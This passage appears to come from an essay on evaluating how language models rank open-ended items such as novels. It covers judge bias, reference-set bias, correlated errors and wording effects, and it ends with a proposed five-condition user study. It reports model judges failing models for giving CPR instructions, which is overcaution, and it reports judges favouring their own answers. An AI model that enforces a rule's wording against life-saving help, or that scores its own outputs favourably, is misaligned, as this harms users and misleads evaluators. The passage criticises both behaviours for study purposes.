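
The judges sometimes followed a rule's wording rather than its purpose. One OpenAI rule required models to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and to disclaim expertise. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the instructions could have saved a life.

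A judge could make the same kind of mistake by applying a rule such as "State the criterion behind every ranking" too literally. The judge might pass "Ranked by overall quality," which doesn't help the user understand the ranking, and fail "Ten novels that changed how later writers worked," which makes the standard clear without calling it a criterion. The rule should therefore include its purpose and examples of both kinds of answer.

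### Biased lists, shared tastes and changed wording

The reference set can bias a test of breadth. Kirsten and colleagues acknowledge that the Wikipedia lists they used may reflect existing biases. If a reference set has 70 English-language novels out of 100, a model can reach 70% coverage without naming any translations. If *Godan* is missing from the set, a model gets no credit for naming it. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using lists from several countries, reporting coverage for each, and letting experts add good novels that the models suggest.

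Baselines can also mislead, as the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind paper showed. The fairest baseline for a model's lists is usually lists that people wrote in answer to the same question.

Model judges are cheap, but they seem to predict people's taste poorly. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models predicted which of two pieces of writing people preferred and were right 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Model judges may also favour answers like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, each of the eight judges favoured its own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour related models, so switching to another model from the same company may not help.

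Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

If all ten judges learned that *Ulysses* is a masterpiece from the same essays, their agreement is weak evidence that a list ranking it first is good.

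A scoring guide can also favour one default before anyone applies it. *Argument-Based Comparative Question Answering Evaluation Benchmark*, by Nikishina, Anwar and colleagues, scores comparisons of two things out of 19 points, including one point for a short, explicit final choice. A reply that recommends one novel for influence and another for enjoyment would lose that point, even if it helped the user more than a single choice would.

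A result may depend on the wording of the question, since Blumer and colleagues found that small changes in wording shift models' preferences. The application can matter even more. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), one model compared 15 countries on subjective traits. New wording significantly changed 12% of the results, and a new deployment context changed 45%. A test should therefore use several wordings and run inside the product people use.

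### A study of all four defaults

No published study has compared the four defaults directly. A fair comparison would use the same model, questions and people for each default, changing only the instruction. A fifth condition with no instruction would show whether choosing a default improves on what the model already does.

The study could recruit 1,000 people and use 25 questions about novels, films, cities and other subjects:

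1. Each person gets five questions, one in each condition. The researchers rotate the combinations so that 40 people see each question in each condition.
2. Before seeing any list, people write down what they want it for, which criteria matter to them and what they already know. The researchers hide these notes from the model and later score its answers against them.
3. The model gives ten items with one-line descriptions. With people's permission, it has access to their real memories in every condition, but only the context instruction tells it to use them. The stated-criteria list has an extra sentence, so the other lists get a neutral sentence of similar length.
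4. People choose an item or reject the list, and then say what standard they think it used.
5. A sixth question includes a firm requirement, such as a maximum length. Half of the lists contain one item that breaks it, and the researchers record who removes that item.
6. A month later, people report whether they tried their choice and whether they regret it.

Each condition would produce 1,000 ordinary answers, enough to detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in the share of people who tried their choice. The planted mistake would appear in only 100 lists per condition, so comparisons using those lists could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

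The researchers would also ask each question 100 times in each condition and apply the survey, paired-user, coverage and criterion-swap tests. They should calculate the effective number of items people chose in each condition, because no participant can see whether everyone else is reading the same book.

"Which default is best?" is itself an open-ended ranking question, so combining the results into one score would require weights. If one default did at least as well as another on every measure and better on some, it would score higher whatever the weights. Otherwise, researchers should report each measure separately and publish any weights before they see the data.
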